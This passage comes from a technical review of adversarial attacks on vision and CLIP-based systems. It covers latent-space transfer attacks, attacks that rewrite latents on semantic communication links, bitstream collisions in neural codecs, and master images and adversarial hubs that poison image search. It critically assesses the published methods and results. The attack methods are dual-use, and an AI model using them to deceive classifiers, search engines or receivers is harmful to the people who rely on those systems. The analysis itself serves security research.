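| ResNet-50 | 89.9% / 83.4% | 86.5% / 72.8% | 22.26 dB | 25.0 to 27.0 dB |
| ResNet-152 | 92.4% / 90.6% | 91.7% / 82.5% | 21.99 dB | 24.9 to 27.5 dB |
| VGG-16 | 98.4% / 79.3% | 97.2% / 63.8% | 18.75 dB | 24.9 to 27.8 dB |

Leaving out the attacked network lowers the first pair of averages to 88.7% and 81.3%. With either ResNet, the latent attack's lead came entirely from the transformers, because at least one pixel attack did better on each of the four other convolutional networks. The latent attack also did well against defences that try to clean the image or make the classifier more robust. With ResNet-50, its success rate averaged 70.8% over five defences, compared with 47.9% for the best rival attack.

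Shaar's group attributes the transfer to the decoder, which they say turns latent changes into smooth, coarse patterns that different architectures are more likely to share. To test part of this, they subtracted each of 100 photographs from its adversarial version and measured how much of the difference was coarse and how much was fine. The latent attack's changes were more concentrated in coarse patterns than those of any rival attack. They also tended to follow the outline of the object, while the pixel attacks spread texture over the whole picture.

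The frequency analysis doesn't establish that the coarseness of the changes causes the transfer. The same paper has some evidence against that explanation. Stronger blurring of the change to the latent made the changes coarser but lowered the average success rate from 97.8% to 82.3%. Blurring also makes the changes smaller, which might explain the drop by itself. A fair test would compare coarse and fine changes of equal size.

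### The attack exceeds its pixel limit

PSNR also makes it possible to check whether the attacks had the same budget. With pixel values between 0 and 1, it is ten times the base-10 logarithm of one over the mean squared error. If no pixel moves by more than 16/255, the mean squared error is at most $(16/255)^2$, so

$$\mathrm{PSNR} \ge 20\log_{10}\frac{255}{16} \approx 24.05 \text{ dB}$$

All six pixel attacks average more than this, but the latent attack averages less, so at least some of its images must break the limit. Its average of 22.26 dB corresponds to a typical pixel change of about 20/255. With VGG-16, where its lead over the other attacks is largest, the typical change is nearly 30/255.

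The penalty is too weak to enforce the limit. If every pixel exceeded the limit by 10/255, the penalty would be about 0.39. Cross-entropy, which has no upper bound, rises by that much when the probability of the correct label falls by a third, so the attack can gain more from exceeding the limit than it loses to the penalty. When Shaar and colleagues varied $\epsilon$ from 4/255 to 32/255, the success rate stayed between 89.5% and 89.9%, which it would not have done if the limit were constraining the attack.

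Part of the error comes from the VAE, since encoding and decoding a photograph without any attack gives a PSNR of only 25.98 dB. If that error is unrelated to the change that the attack adds, the attack's own share is about 15/255 for ResNet-50 and 26/255 for VGG-16. The pixel attacks on ResNet-50 made changes of between 11/255 and 14/255, so the budgets were fairly close on this network. The latent attack's LPIPS, a measure of perceptual distance, was 0.235 on ResNet-50, level with the best pixel attack at 0.232 and better than the other five. The comparison is therefore reasonable for ResNet-50 if one cares about perceived difference, but not for VGG-16, where the latent attack has a much larger pixel change and an LPIPS of 0.320, almost as bad as the worst pixel attack.

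The group also removed parts of the method one at a time, with ResNet-50 as the attacked network.

| Version | Success | PSNR |
|---|---|---|
| VAE alone, no attack | 10.2% | 25.98 dB |
| Latent optimisation only | 96.8% | 19.87 dB |
| + random transformations | 98.1% | 19.31 dB |
| + pixel penalty, no transformations | 96.5% | 20.24 dB |
| + blurring, no transformations | 82.0% | 22.98 dB |
| Transformations and blurring | 90.3% | 22.06 dB |
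| Full method | 89.9% | 22.26 dB |

Nearly all of the transfer comes from optimising the latent. The paper calls the random transformations the main driver of transfer, but they add only 1.3 points without blurring and 8.3 with it. The versions with the best image quality succeed least often. The paper doesn't test a version that optimises pixels with the same loss, transformations and PSNR, so the decoder's contribution can't be separated from the effect of a larger change to the image.

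In a test of whether people notice the changes, eight participants viewed 50 unaltered photographs and 50 images from each of four attacks, and judged whether each image was original or modified. They judged 91.5% of the unaltered photographs to be original. For the latent attack the figure was 19.0%, similar to the 19.2% and 11.5% for two pixel attacks. DiffAttack, which is based on a diffusion model, reached 57.0% but fooled far fewer classifiers. Eight people are too few to rank attacks whose scores differ by a few points, but enough to show that the latent attack's changes are usually visible.

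Nobody asked the participants what the pictures showed. If they still saw the original object, as the objective and the moderate pixel changes suggest, the attack is the same kind of case as the FuseDream dog. It would then weaken the case for using a second model as judge, since changes made against one classifier fooled most of the others. A SigLIP score is a stricter test, however, because the image has to score well on the same chosen sentence under both CLIP and SigLIP. Any wrong label counted as a success against the classifiers, and the wrong labels may have differed between them.

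### Recognisable pictures without a trained decoder

Pixels don't have to produce noise. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, noticed while working on a more robust classifier that an attack looks interpretable when one writes it as a sum of changes at several resolutions. Fort and Whitaker developed the idea into Direct Ascent Synthesis, published in February 2025, which optimises a set of images $P_r$ from 1 by 1 up to 224 by 224 pixels. The program enlarges each to full size and adds them up:

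$$x = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\tanh\Big(\sum_r \mathrm{resize}_{224}(P_r)\Big)$$

The hyperbolic tangent keeps the pixel values between 0 and 1. Every ordinary image is still available, because the largest component could represent it alone. But the direction of each gradient step changes, much as it does with a decoder's Jacobian.

In a two-pixel example, let $x_1 = a + b_1$ and $x_2 = a + b_2$, where $a$ is the coarse component and $b_1$ and $b_2$ make up the fine component. If the pixel gradient is (1, 1), the gradient for $a$ is their sum, 2, so a step of size $\eta$ moves $a$ by $-2\eta$ and each $b$ by $-\eta$. Both pixels therefore change by $-3\eta$. If the pixel gradient is (1, −1), the sum is zero, so $a$ does not move and the pixels change by only $-\eta$ and $\eta$. The same step size thus moves a shared pattern three times as far as one that alternates from pixel to pixel. The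 shared pattern's advantage is much greater in a full image, because a coarse component adds up the gradient over thousands of pixels while most fine noise cancels.

Fort and Whitaker illustrate the effect with three versions of one run. Optimising raw pixels gave an adversarial pattern. Adding random shifts, noise and an ensemble of CLIP models gave some structure but no coherent picture. Adding multiple resolutions as well gave a natural-looking image. Their images also have roughly the same balance of fine and coarse detail as photographs. They published no FID, and admit that quality varies between runs and prompts.

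*Implicit Inversion Turns CLIP into a Decoder* (D'Orazio, Briglia and colleagues, 2026) uses a small network that takes a pixel's coordinates and outputs its colour. The network represents a single image, and the optimisation adjusts its weights to reduce the CLIP loss. The early layers mostly control coarse patterns and the later layers fine ones, so the highest learning rate goes to the early layers first and then to the later ones. The first version of the paper, from 2025, described the method as working without any decoder. The 2026 version says that it has no *pretrained* decoder, which is more accurate, since a network that turns numbers into an image is a decoder even if it hasn't been trained on other images.

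The full method does, however, take information from photographs. It starts from a network fitted to a blurred photograph whose caption resembles the prompt, and an extra loss keeps the result's embedding near those of similar photographs. It also tries to correct for the modality gap by computing the rotation $R$ that best maps text embeddings onto image embeddings for the captioned photographs closest to the prompt, and using $R e_t$ as the target instead of $e_t$.

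The group used 10,000 COCO captions to compare their method with Direct Ascent Synthesis and with an earlier method by Kazemi, Chegini and colleagues (2024) that optimises pixels from a random start. The plain version of D'Orazio's method starts from random weights and leaves out the photographs and the rotation.

| Method, with ordinary CLIP | FID | CLIP | Inception Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kazemi's pixel method | 140.1 | 0.61 | 4.8 |
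| Direct Ascent Synthesis, one CLIP model | 161.8 | 0.23 | 5.7 |
| Direct Ascent Synthesis, three CLIP models | 121.6 | 0.37 | 8.4 |
| Coordinate network, plain | 92.7 | 0.47 | 9.5 |
| Coordinate network, full | 72.5 | 0.39 | 9.5 |

The pixel method has by far the highest CLIP score and the lowest Inception Score, as in Lao Beyer's experiment. The plain coordinate network has a better FID than every row above it, which means much of the improvement doesn't require a trained decoder or example photographs. Adding them improves FID further and lowers the CLIP score.

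The figures for Direct Ascent Synthesis are harder to trust. A CLIP score of 0.23 is lower than a well-matched photograph would get, which is odd for a method that maximises this score, and the same method scored 0.38 on another set of captions. Fort and Whitaker also found three models only slightly better than one, but here the difference is large. The run with one model may have gone badly.

D'Orazio and colleagues also removed components from their full method, this time on 1,000 captions. Removing only the coarse-to-fine schedule raised FID from 107.1 to 185.1. But removing both the schedule and the rotation gave an FID of only 111.3, and removing both the schedule and the photograph loss gave 119.7. If the schedule were essential by itself, those two versions should also have done badly. The components evidently interact, and it isn't clear which of them keeps the pictures coherent.

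### Changing CLIP instead of the image

Another way to get meaningful pictures from pixels is to change the scorer. *CLIPAG* (Ganz and Elad, 2023) trains CLIP's image encoder further on adversarial examples. For each captioned image, the method finds the small pixel change that most reduces the match with the caption, then adjusts the encoder so that the altered image matches the caption again. The text encoder stays frozen. The changes average only about 1/255 per pixel value because the aim was to improve the gradients while keeping what CLIP had already learned.

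With ordinary CLIP, the gradient of the score with respect to the pixels looks like blocky noise. After this training, it shows shapes related to the text. A plausible reason is that training against small changes to the pixels shrinks the gradient wherever the encoder doesn't need it, because a small change of length $r$ can alter the score by at most roughly $r$ times the length of the gradient. What remains is more likely to be what the encoder needs to tell objects apart. Earlier work found the same in ordinary classifiers, and Ganz and Elad cite an analysis that attributes it to robustness against changes that lead off the image manifold.

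Ganz and Elad then made pictures by optimising pixels alone, starting from a low-resolution image that roughly suited the prompt and averaging over random alterations. On 100 COCO captions, a separate CLIP-type model gave these pictures an average score of 36.8, compared with 33.4 for VQGAN with ordinary CLIP and 34.3 for VQGAN with the retrained CLIP. Removing the decoder therefore improved the match with the text when the scorer was suitable. The scores don't measure realism, and Ganz and Elad mention that their pictures tend to look colourful and artistic.

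*Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* compares ordinary and adversarially trained encoders more directly. The researchers started from a noisy grey image and optimised its pixels towards a sentence, constrained only to the valid range of colours. Ordinary CLIP mostly produced noise, while the adversarially trained encoders produced recognisable subjects, including famous paintings and public figures. Images optimised towards a photograph's embedding were more realistic than those optimised towards a text, and the researchers suspect the modality gap is the cause. When they averaged over random alterations, as Ganz and Elad do, ordinary CLIP could also produce meaningful images, though clearly worse ones than the adversarially trained encoders did.

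A test with line drawings separates the effect of the scorer from that of the random alterations. CLIPDraw, an earlier program, optimises the positions and colours of curves, so it can't draw pixel noise. Ganz and Elad ran it on 100 prompts with both versions of CLIP. They then measured how often a separate model could pick out the right prompt for each drawing, which guessing would do 1% of the time.

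| | No random alterations | With random alterations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 1% | 70% |
| Adversarially trained CLIP | 32% | 72% |

With ordinary CLIP and no random alterations, the curves did no better than chance, so limiting what the optimiser can draw does not guarantee a meaningful picture. Random alterations and an adversarially trained scorer each helped. The alterations helped more, and the new scorer added little when combined with them. Adversarial training showed a larger benefit when a second model judged the pictures. Accuracy with random alterations then rose from 31% to 52% when Ganz and Elad changed the scorer.

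### How much the decoder contributes

FID on COCO captions roughly indicates how much a trained decoder matters, although papers use different numbers of captions. With BigGAN as the decoder, BigSleep scored 66.5 and FuseDream 21.2. Without a trained decoder, D'Orazio's method scored 72.5 and Ganz and Elad's pixel optimisation scored 42.3. Ganz and Elad later trained a larger CLIP model for making images, and optimising pixels with it gave an FID of 23.4, according to D'Orazio and colleagues' comparison.

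These results suggest that a decoder isn't necessary, but they don't show that any constraint will do, since CLIPDraw's curves failed on their own. The methods that produced realistic images all used knowledge of natural images from a source other than ordinary CLIP. FuseDream gets it from BigGAN's weights, and Ganz and Elad's method gets it from further training of the scorer. A preference for coarse patterns requires no such knowledge, and it seems to be enough for a recognisable picture but not a realistic one.

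How tightly the decoder constrains the image probably matters too, as it did among the versions of TiTok. For a 256 by 256 image, the Stable Diffusion VAE in Shaar's attack has a latent of 4,096 continuous numbers, enough to reproduce most photographs fairly closely. That leaves far more room than TiTok's 32 codes for changes that fool a model without changing the subject. The TiTok experiment also used a different loss, so comparing it with Shaar's attack can't show how much the size of the latent matters. A cleaner test would start from the same photographs, optimise the same CLIP loss through both decoders and directly on pixels, with the same random alterations, and ask people what they see in the results.

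## The attack on semantic communication systems

Semantic communication is a proposed way of sending pictures, speech or text as a learned latent, from which the receiver's decoder rebuilds the content. An ordinary digital link is designed to deliver every bit correctly, but a semantic link only has to deliver the meaning, or whatever the receiver's task requires, so the sender can leave out details that the decoder can fill in. With the 32-code version of TiTok, a picture would take 384 bits.

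*Secure Digital Semantic Communications* (Chen, Yang et al., 2025) distinguishes analog systems from digital ones. In an analog system, the values of the encoder's latent directly set the strength of the radio signal, and the decoder receives a slightly noisy copy of them. A digital system converts the latent into bits, for instance codebook indices, and sends them with ordinary modulation. An attacker can disturb an analog latent by any small amount, but on a digital link the attacker has to change bits, and a single changed index makes the decoder look up a different codebook entry.

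### An attacker who can rewrite the latent

Xi and Zhu assume that every device uses the same encoder $f$ and decoder $g$, much as today's devices share standard error-correcting codes. They also assume that the format of the latent is public, the weights stay fixed after training, and the attacker has a copy of the decoder. The attacker sits between sender and receiver, reads the latent $z$, and passes on an altered latent $z'$. The attacker wants the decoded image $g(z')$ to show content of their choice, and wants $z'$ to have the same statistics as an ordinary latent to avoid detection.

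To replace a message, an attacker must keep the original from reaching the receiver, for example by controlling a relay or impersonating a base station. This requires more access than listening to a radio link, which anyone nearby can do. Xi and Zhu motivate the attack with the openness of the wireless medium, but that openness doesn't make replacement easy.

An attacker needs more than write access to change a cat into a tiger. When Xi and Zhu added random noise to latents, the decoder produced blurred and distorted pictures. One reason is that a random direction in a large latent space is nearly perpendicular to any given direction. In a latent of 256 numbers, a random step typically moves only about a sixteenth as far along the gradient as a gradient step of the same length, and half the time it moves the wrong way. The rest of the step makes changes unrelated to turning the cat into a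 tiger.

### The gradient attack and the diffusion attack

Xi and Zhu call their gradient attack TTA-LM, short for test-time adaptation latent manipulation. The attacker intercepts $z$ and decodes it to get an approximate copy of the sender's picture. From there, the attacker runs the CLIP loop towards the target sentence, using the semantic loss and plain gradient descent. After the loop converges, the attacker sends the final latent to the receiver.

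Xi and Zhu describe TTA-LM as training-free and model-agnostic. It is training-free, but it needs a differentiable copy of the particular decoder the receiver uses. They also criticise earlier attacks for often relying on access to gradients, but TTA-LM also relies on it.

Their other attack, DiR (diffusion-based re-encoding), uses a text-guided diffusion model that works on latents. It first mixes the intercepted latent with random noise $\epsilon$:

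$$z_T = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_T}\; z + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_T}\;\epsilon$$

The model then removes the noise step by step, guided by the target sentence, and the attacker sends the result. $\bar\alpha_T$ controls how much of the original scene can remain. At 0.5 the latent and the noise have equal weight. Near zero, almost nothing of the original is left, and the attack amounts to generating a new picture. Xi and Zhu do not report the value of $\bar\alpha_T$ or name the diffusion model.

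The abstract and the detailed method give descriptions of DiR that don't quite fit together. In the abstract, the attacker generates a new version of the content and encodes it again. In the method, the diffusion model edits the intercepted latent directly, so no picture is needed. Direct editing requires a diffusion model trained on this codec's latent space. With a model made for a different latent space, the attacker would have to decode the picture, edit it and encode it again.

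The diffusion model is trained to imitate normal latents, so its outputs should resemble them. The TTA-LM loss, however, has no term that keeps $z'$ close to normal latents, although this is one of the attacker's two stated aims.

### What Xi and Zhu tested

The experiments use colour images of 256 by 256 pixels and four tokenizers: VQGAN, TiTok, One-D-Piece and IBQ. Like TiTok, One-D-Piece produces a one-dimensional list of codes, but the length of its list varies with the quality required. IBQ is a vector-quantised tokenizer whose training method keeps a large codebook in use. The link is digital and error-free, so the tests leave out the channel noise included in the paper's system model.

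For TTA-LM, Xi and Zhu show example pictures for each tokenizer with two targets, "A photo of dogs" and "A photo of a tiger". They describe the results as dog-like or tiger-like, with realistic textures and backgrounds. For DiR they show examples for six targets: a tiger, a ship, a green apple, a cat, a sheep and a dog.

Xi and Zhu's only evidence is their examples. They don't say how many pictures they tried or how many attempts succeeded, and they give no step size, number of steps or running time. They announce tests on systems where the receiver outputs a label instead of a picture, but report no results. The examples show that the attack can work on all four tokenizers, but not how often, because a method that succeeds once in twenty attempts could produce the same pictures.

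No measurement supports the claim that altered latents keep their normal statistics. Part of it is trivially true. In the 32-code TiTok, every 12-bit index has a codebook entry, so every string of 384 bits is a valid message, and a receiver can't reject an altered latent for having the wrong format. But some combinations of codes may be rare in real pictures. To test whether altered latents contain such combinations, one could train a model on ordinary code sequences and check whether it assigns lower probability to the altered ones.

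### Codes that the link can carry

The TTA-LM update treats the latent as continuous, without quantising it, but a vector-quantised system on a digital link can only send indices of codebook entries. In the earlier example with codebook entries at 0 and 1, suppose the optimiser moves a code from 0 to 0.4. The attacker's copy of the decoder receives 0.4 and may output an image that starts to resemble a tiger. The link, however, carries the index of the nearest entry, which is still the one at 0. If every code stays nearest to its original entry, the receiver gets exactly the picture the sender sent. If only some codes switch, the receiver decodes a mixture of original and changed entries that the attacker never scored.

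The remedy is to quantise the latents in every round and use the straight-through estimator, as Lao Beyer and colleagues do. Xi and Zhu cite that work, and their code may do the same, but their update rule doesn't include these steps, so a reader can't tell whether the example pictures come from latents that the link could carry.

### VQGAN and unrelated starting pictures

The success on VQGAN is surprising, because Lao Beyer's group got spatially incoherent pictures and their worst FID from a two-dimensional VQGAN grid. Both results can be right, though. The grid's SigLIP score was nearly as good as TiTok's, so its pictures did match their prompts, and a few well-chosen examples could look convincing even if the average picture doesn't. A cat covered in stripes might also count as "tiger-like". A success rate judged by people would show how reliably the attack works on VQGAN.

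The starting picture is likely to be a bigger problem for an attacker, because the sender chooses it. Lao Beyer and colleagues got their best results from photographs that already suited the prompt. Randomly assigned photographs gave an average SigLIP score of −0.3, which was worse than the 1.7 they got by starting from random codes. Turning a cat into a tiger is an easy case, and an attacker who wants to turn a parked car into a tiger should expect to fail more often.

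### Real-time manipulation

Xi and Zhu say that TTA-LM enables real-time manipulation, but they publish no timing. The comparable loop on TiTok took 7 seconds per image on an A100. *From Semantic to Token Communication* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reviews an image-transmission design that takes between 27 and 44 milliseconds to send a picture, depending on channel quality. The loop would have to run roughly 160 to 260 times faster to match that. Video at 25 frames per second would leave time for one gradient step per frame.

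Extra GPUs would let the attacker process many pictures at once, but wouldn't shorten the delay for any one of them by much. A delay of several seconds might go unnoticed when somebody sends a single photograph, but it would be obvious in a video call.

### Sending a different picture

A much simpler attack under the same assumptions is to run any photograph of a tiger through the public encoder and send the result in place of the intercepted latent. This doesn't require CLIP, gradients or a diffusion model, and the attacker can encode the photograph in advance, leaving nothing to compute during transmission. Because the latent is a real photograph's encoding, it should pass a statistical test at least as well as an optimised latent. Xi and Zhu allow their attacker to replace the latent entirely, but they don't compare their attacks with this one.

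The optimisation can keep the rest of the scene while changing the subject. This matters if a security camera always shows the same courtyard, because a tiger in the courtyard might go unnoticed as an attack where a tiger in a jungle would not. Lao Beyer and colleagues show that the optimisation can preserve a subject's pose while changing what the subject is. However, the attacker could also decode the intercepted latent, add a tiger with any image editor, and encode the edited picture. This would also keep the courtyard, and the attacker could check the result before sending it.

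| Attack | What the attacker needs besides write access | Does the scene survive? | Is the latent normal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Nothing | Only as a distorted picture | Probably not |
| Encode another photograph | Encoder | No | Yes |
| Decode, edit, encode again | Encoder, decoder, image editor | Yes, outside the edited area | Probably |
| DiR | Diffusion model for this latent space | Depends on the amount of noise | Probably, but not measured |
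| TTA-LM | Decoder with gradients, CLIP | Partly | Not measured |

TTA-LM's remaining advantage is that it doesn't need an image editor or a second generative model. This mattered more in 2021 than it does now that good image editors are easy to get. To show a larger advantage, Xi and Zhu would have to compare the attacks on the same pictures and measure both how often people see the target and how much of the background stays the same.

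The simple replacement also shows that the weakness isn't specific to semantic communication. On an unprotected link, the same attacker could replace one JPEG file with another. If the receiver checks that each message came from the sender unaltered, every attack in the table fails.

### Fooling the sender's encoder

Earlier attackers had less power over the link. *Adversarial examples for generative models* (Kos, Fischer and Song, 2017) describes two people who save bandwidth by sharing a VAE and sending only latents. The attacker can't change the bytes in transit, but can put a picture on a web page and hope that the sender forwards it. The sender sees a kitten, while the receiver's decoder produces something else, such as a request for money.

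To build such a picture, the attacker chooses a target image $x_t$ and encodes it as $z_t = f(x_t)$. The attacker then adjusts the pixels of the kitten picture $x$ to obtain a picture $x^*$ that minimises

$$\lambda\,\|x - x^*\| + \|z_t - f(x^*)\|$$

The first term keeps the picture looking like a kitten, and the second makes its latent match the target's. An attacker with write access could skip the optimisation and send $z_t$ directly, as in the simple replacement described above. But a check that the message is unaltered won't catch the optimised picture, because the sender encodes and sends it willingly.

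Kos and colleagues tested the idea on small images, using a VAE trained with a GAN's discriminator. On photographs of house numbers, about 85 of 100 attacks that matched latents made the decoder produce a convincing zero. A version that compared decoded images instead succeeded in only about 5 of 100, although the two versions did equally well on handwritten digits. Matching latents was also faster, at about a quarter of a second per image, because the decoder doesn't have to run in every round.

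Another version of the attack took its loss from a classifier trained on the latents. On handwritten digits it fooled this classifier every time, but many of the decoded pictures didn't show the target digit. A CLIP loss can similarly fall without the right picture appearing.

Learned image compression has a related weakness. In *Bitstream Collisions in Neural Image Compression via Adversarial Perturbations*, Madden, Dorje and Li (2025) altered a picture until it compressed to exactly the same bits as a different target picture. Gradient descent on all the pixels either failed to match the bits or turned the original into the target. Changing only every third row of pixels solved both problems. The altered pictures were noisy, but still looked much more like the original than the target.

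The table shows the share of successful attacks as a range across three sets of photographs. The scale hyperprior is a more elaborate model than the other two. A higher quality setting uses more bits per picture.

| Quality setting | Two simpler learned codecs | Scale hyperprior codec | JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 5% to 33% | 0% |
| 2 | 100% | 4% to 17% | 0% |
| 3 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 32% to 94% | 0% | 0% |
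| 5 and above | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Strong compression made the attack easier, presumably because more pictures have to share each string of bits. Madden and colleagues, like Xi and Zhu, leave quantisation out of their gradient, but after every step they compress the picture with the actual codec and compare its bits with the target's. A low loss therefore counts as a success only if the bits match. The same check would have answered the question about quantisation in TTA-LM.

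Other attacks on learned codecs don't try to substitute a chosen picture. *MALICE* (2022) alters images so that they take up more space when compressed, up to 40 times as much with one codec. *Reconstruction Distortion of Learned Image Compression with Imperceptible Perturbations* (2023) badly distorts the decompressed image by making barely visible changes to the original.

### Disturbing the signal

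An attacker who can't block the original message can still transmit a signal that adds to it. Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Is Semantic Communications Secure?*, using an analog system that sends handwritten digits to a receiver, where a classifier reads them. They used the fast gradient sign method to compute disturbances for the image before encoding, for the radio signal, or for both. Disturbing both worked best. Random noise on the radio signal needed far more power to do similar damage, which fits what Xi and Zhu found when they changed latents at random.

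With a disturbance of strength 0.3 on the input image, the classifier's accuracy fell to 11%, about what guessing would give. Sagduyu and colleagues emphasise that the mean squared error of the decoded image stayed small, at 0.09, compared with 0.019 without an attack. It is hard to accept that 0.09 is small, because if pixel values run from 0 to 1, a plain grey square of average brightness would have an error of about 0.095 on these digits. The attack clearly defeats the classifier, but the error figure doesn't show that a person would still see the right digit.

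In *SignDeepSC*, Alhaj, Tajeddine and Sarieddeen (2026) attacked a system that sends English sentences. They optimised a disturbance over ten gradient steps and added it to the transmitted signal. BLEU, a score for how many short word sequences match the original, fell from 0.74 to 0.03. A measure of similarity in meaning fell from 0.88 to 0.51. In another test, output with almost no correct word sequences still scored 0.46 on similarity, so at 0.51 very little of the meaning can have survived.

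Both groups show that using gradients to alter the signal does much more damage than adding noise. Neither tried to make the receiver output a picture or sentence chosen by the attacker. Sagduyu's group did test attacks aimed at a chosen digit label, and these succeeded less often on average than attacks for which any wrong label counted as success.

### Relays, and work since December 2025

TTA-LM seems to have no published replication as of early December 2026. The closest later work concerns relays, which receive a latent and pass it on, and so are already in the position Xi and Zhu's attacker needs. *Semantic Leakage and Privacy Preservation in Relay-Assisted Semantic Communications* (2026) finds that an untrusted relay can reconstruct the content about as well as the intended receiver, without access to the source data. This supports the first step of TTA-LM, in which the attacker decodes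 the intercepted latent.

*AI-Native Task-Oriented Semantic Communications over a Relay* (2026) studies a relay that also alters what it forwards. The attacker trains a network to produce disturbances while the communication system's weights stay frozen. The training objective pushes the receiver's predictions towards equal probability for every answer and away from the predictions it would make without an attack. Because this training happens beforehand, the relay doesn't need hundreds of gradient steps for each message, which makes a real-time attack more plausible than with TTA-LM. The attack makes the receiver less accurate but doesn't let the attacker choose what the receiver sees.

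A relay also matters because it may be a legitimate part of the system. The survey *Secure Semantic Communications via AI Defenses* (2026) focuses on threats that remain when encryption and authentication work correctly. Those protections would stop an outsider from running TTA-LM, which requires reading and rewriting the latent. A dishonest relay could still run it if the system gives the relay the keys to process latents.

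### How close the technology is to use

Semantic communication is still mostly a research subject. Ma and colleagues discuss it as a candidate for sixth-generation (6G) mobile networks and list the remaining obstacles. Large models run too slowly for many real-time uses, especially on phones and other small devices. There is also no common set of codes, so one company's decoder may not be able to interpret a latent from another company's encoder. Retraining the model on the network side can also break compatibility with devices already in use.

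The universal codec that Xi and Zhu assume therefore doesn't exist yet. It might never be needed, because one proposal in the survey has the two ends of a link agree on a tokenizer from a standard list at the start of each session. An attacker could keep a copy of every tokenizer on the list, so this would hardly slow them. A private codec would be a greater obstacle, since TTA-LM needs the decoder's gradients, but it would make it harder for different companies' devices to communicate.

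Learned image compression is further along. Madden and colleagues point to JPEG AI, a standard for neural-network codecs, which comes closer to the shared public decoder in Xi and Zhu's threat model, but they don't include it in their four test systems. Results from TiTok may not carry over to such codecs, because a codec meant for faithful copies has to keep far more of the picture in its latent than TiTok's 32 codes can hold.

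## Related attacks on retrieval, image generators and vision-language models

Several published attacks use the same components as the CLIP loop, but most optimise something other than a decoder's input. The first row of the table describes TTA-LM, the attack on transmitted latents, for comparison.

| Attack | What is optimised | What stays frozen | Loss | Who or what is deceived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
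| TTA-LM | Latent | Decoder, CLIP | One minus the cosine with a target sentence | Viewer of the decoded image |
| Master image, with gradients | Pixels | CLIP | Lowest cosine among many captions, negated | Image search |
| Master image, without gradients | Latent of a VAE | VAE decoder, CLIP | Same | Image search |
| Adversarial hub | Pixels, within a limit | Embedding model | Cosine with the average of many queries, negated | Image search |
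| Prompt attack | Characters in a prompt | CLIP's text encoder, image generator | Cosine between the old and new prompts | Image generator |
| CLIP-ensemble attack | Pixels, within a limit | Several CLIP models | Mismatch with a target image's features | Closed vision-language model |
| Label-free tokenizer attack | Pixels, within a limit | Tokenizer's encoder | Distance the latents move, negated | Any model that reads the codes |
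| Supervised tokenizer attack | Pixels, within a limit | Tokenizer, classifier | Classifier's error, negated | Classifier |

### One image for many searches

An image search engine built on CLIP stores the embedding of every picture in its collection. When somebody types a query, the engine embeds it and returns the pictures with the highest cosine similarity. A picture that scores well with thousands of unrelated queries would therefore turn up in thousands of searches.

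*Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints* describes how to make such a picture. For a list of captions $t_1, \dots, t_n$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\min_k \cos(e_x, e_{t_k})$$

At each step, the gradient comes only from the caption that fits worst. An excellent match with a few captions can't make up for a poor match with the others, as it could if the loss were a sum.

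The researchers minimised this loss in three ways. They ran Adam on the pixels of a random image, and they ran PGD on an ordinary picture, changing each pixel value by at most 15 out of 255. They also searched the latents of Stable Diffusion's VAE with CMA-ES, a method that draws random candidates around its current best guess and moves the guess towards the better ones. This search optimises a decoder's input, as TTA-LM does, but without gradients. It ran for 18,000 rounds with about 31 candidates each, so CLIP scored about 560,000 images.

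The targets were the titles and artists of ten famous paintings.

| Image | Cosine with the ten titles |
|---|---|
| Painting with its own title | 0.27 to 0.33 |
| Painting with another title | 0.03 to 0.20 |
| Master image, Adam on pixels | 0.54 to 0.55 |
| Master image, PGD | 0.45 to 0.49 |
| Master image, VAE latents | 0.32 to 0.38 |

In a search for "Mona Lisa" by Leonardo da Vinci, all three master images would rank above the Mona Lisa. In a second test, the researchers targeted 25 ImageNet classes. The master images outscored 99.92% (Adam), 99.76% (PGD) and 97.92% (VAE latents) of the real photographs of those classes. They also outscored 74% to 89% of the photographs in the other 975 classes, probably because many of those classes are related to the targets.

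The image from the VAE scored lowest, which the researchers attributed to the smaller search space and the lack of gradients. It still scored higher than the real photographs, even though it didn't show what the captions describe. Its latent had 7,056 continuous numbers in the painting test, which is evidently enough to produce images that exploit CLIP's mistakes. The Latent Transfer Attack similarly used a Stable Diffusion VAE to produce images that fool classifiers.

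The researchers attribute this weakness to the modality gap, because ordinary photographs can't get close to the text embeddings but other images can. To test this, they closed about half the gap by shifting CLIP's image and text embeddings towards each other. The existing master images then beat only 1% to 3% of the photographs, but new ones optimised against the shifted model still beat 39% to 63%. The gap clearly matters, but the test doesn't show whether the remaining weakness comes from the half that was left or from something else.

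A master image made with Adam is an abstract pattern, so a person looking at the search results would notice it. In *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024) start from any picture the attacker wants to promote, such as an advertisement, and change no pixel by more than 16/255. They scale the embeddings of 100 sample queries to length 1, average them, and use PGD to maximise the picture's cosine similarity with that average.

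In a test with 5,000 photographs and 25,000 captions, one altered picture ranked first for more than 21,000 of the captions. No unaltered photograph ranked first for more than 102. The test used ImageBind, an embedding model whose image encoder comes from a version of CLIP.

The attack works because captions are close together in the embedding space. In ImageBind, two random captions have an average cosine of 0.219. For a large set of vectors of length 1, the average cosine between the members and their centre is the square root of the average cosine between members, here about 0.47. Zhang and colleagues measured 0.454. A photograph and its own caption have an average cosine of 0.311, so an image close to the centre of the captions scores higher than most correct answers. The altered pictures reached an average cosine of 0.392.

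That result requires the weights of the search engine's embedding model. When the attackers optimised against other models, the altered picture still ranked first for about 77% of captions if one of those models shared the target's image encoder. Against two models with different encoders, the figure was 0.1% to 0.2%. The attackers also tested an image search system from the database company Pinecone, which takes a picture as its query. The altered picture came first for 7.5% of queries and in the top five for 31.7%. The collection held 200 bird photographs, so chance would give about 0.5% and 2.5%. Searching by image is harder to attack because image embeddings also lie close to each other, so the altered picture has to outrank closer matches.

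A search engine can lower the scores of pictures that rank high for too many typical queries. This defence cut the general attack's share of first places from 85% to zero. However, a picture aimed at one group of related captions, such as those about outdoor adventures, still came first for 95.3% of that group. An advertiser would probably prefer this narrower attack, since it reaches people searching for something similar.

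*Vis-Poison* (2026) distinguishes image search systems that match a query directly with image embeddings from those that caption each image and then search the captions. In a caption-based system, a high CLIP score has no direct effect, and the attacker would have to make the captioning model write something that matches the query.

### Changing the prompt

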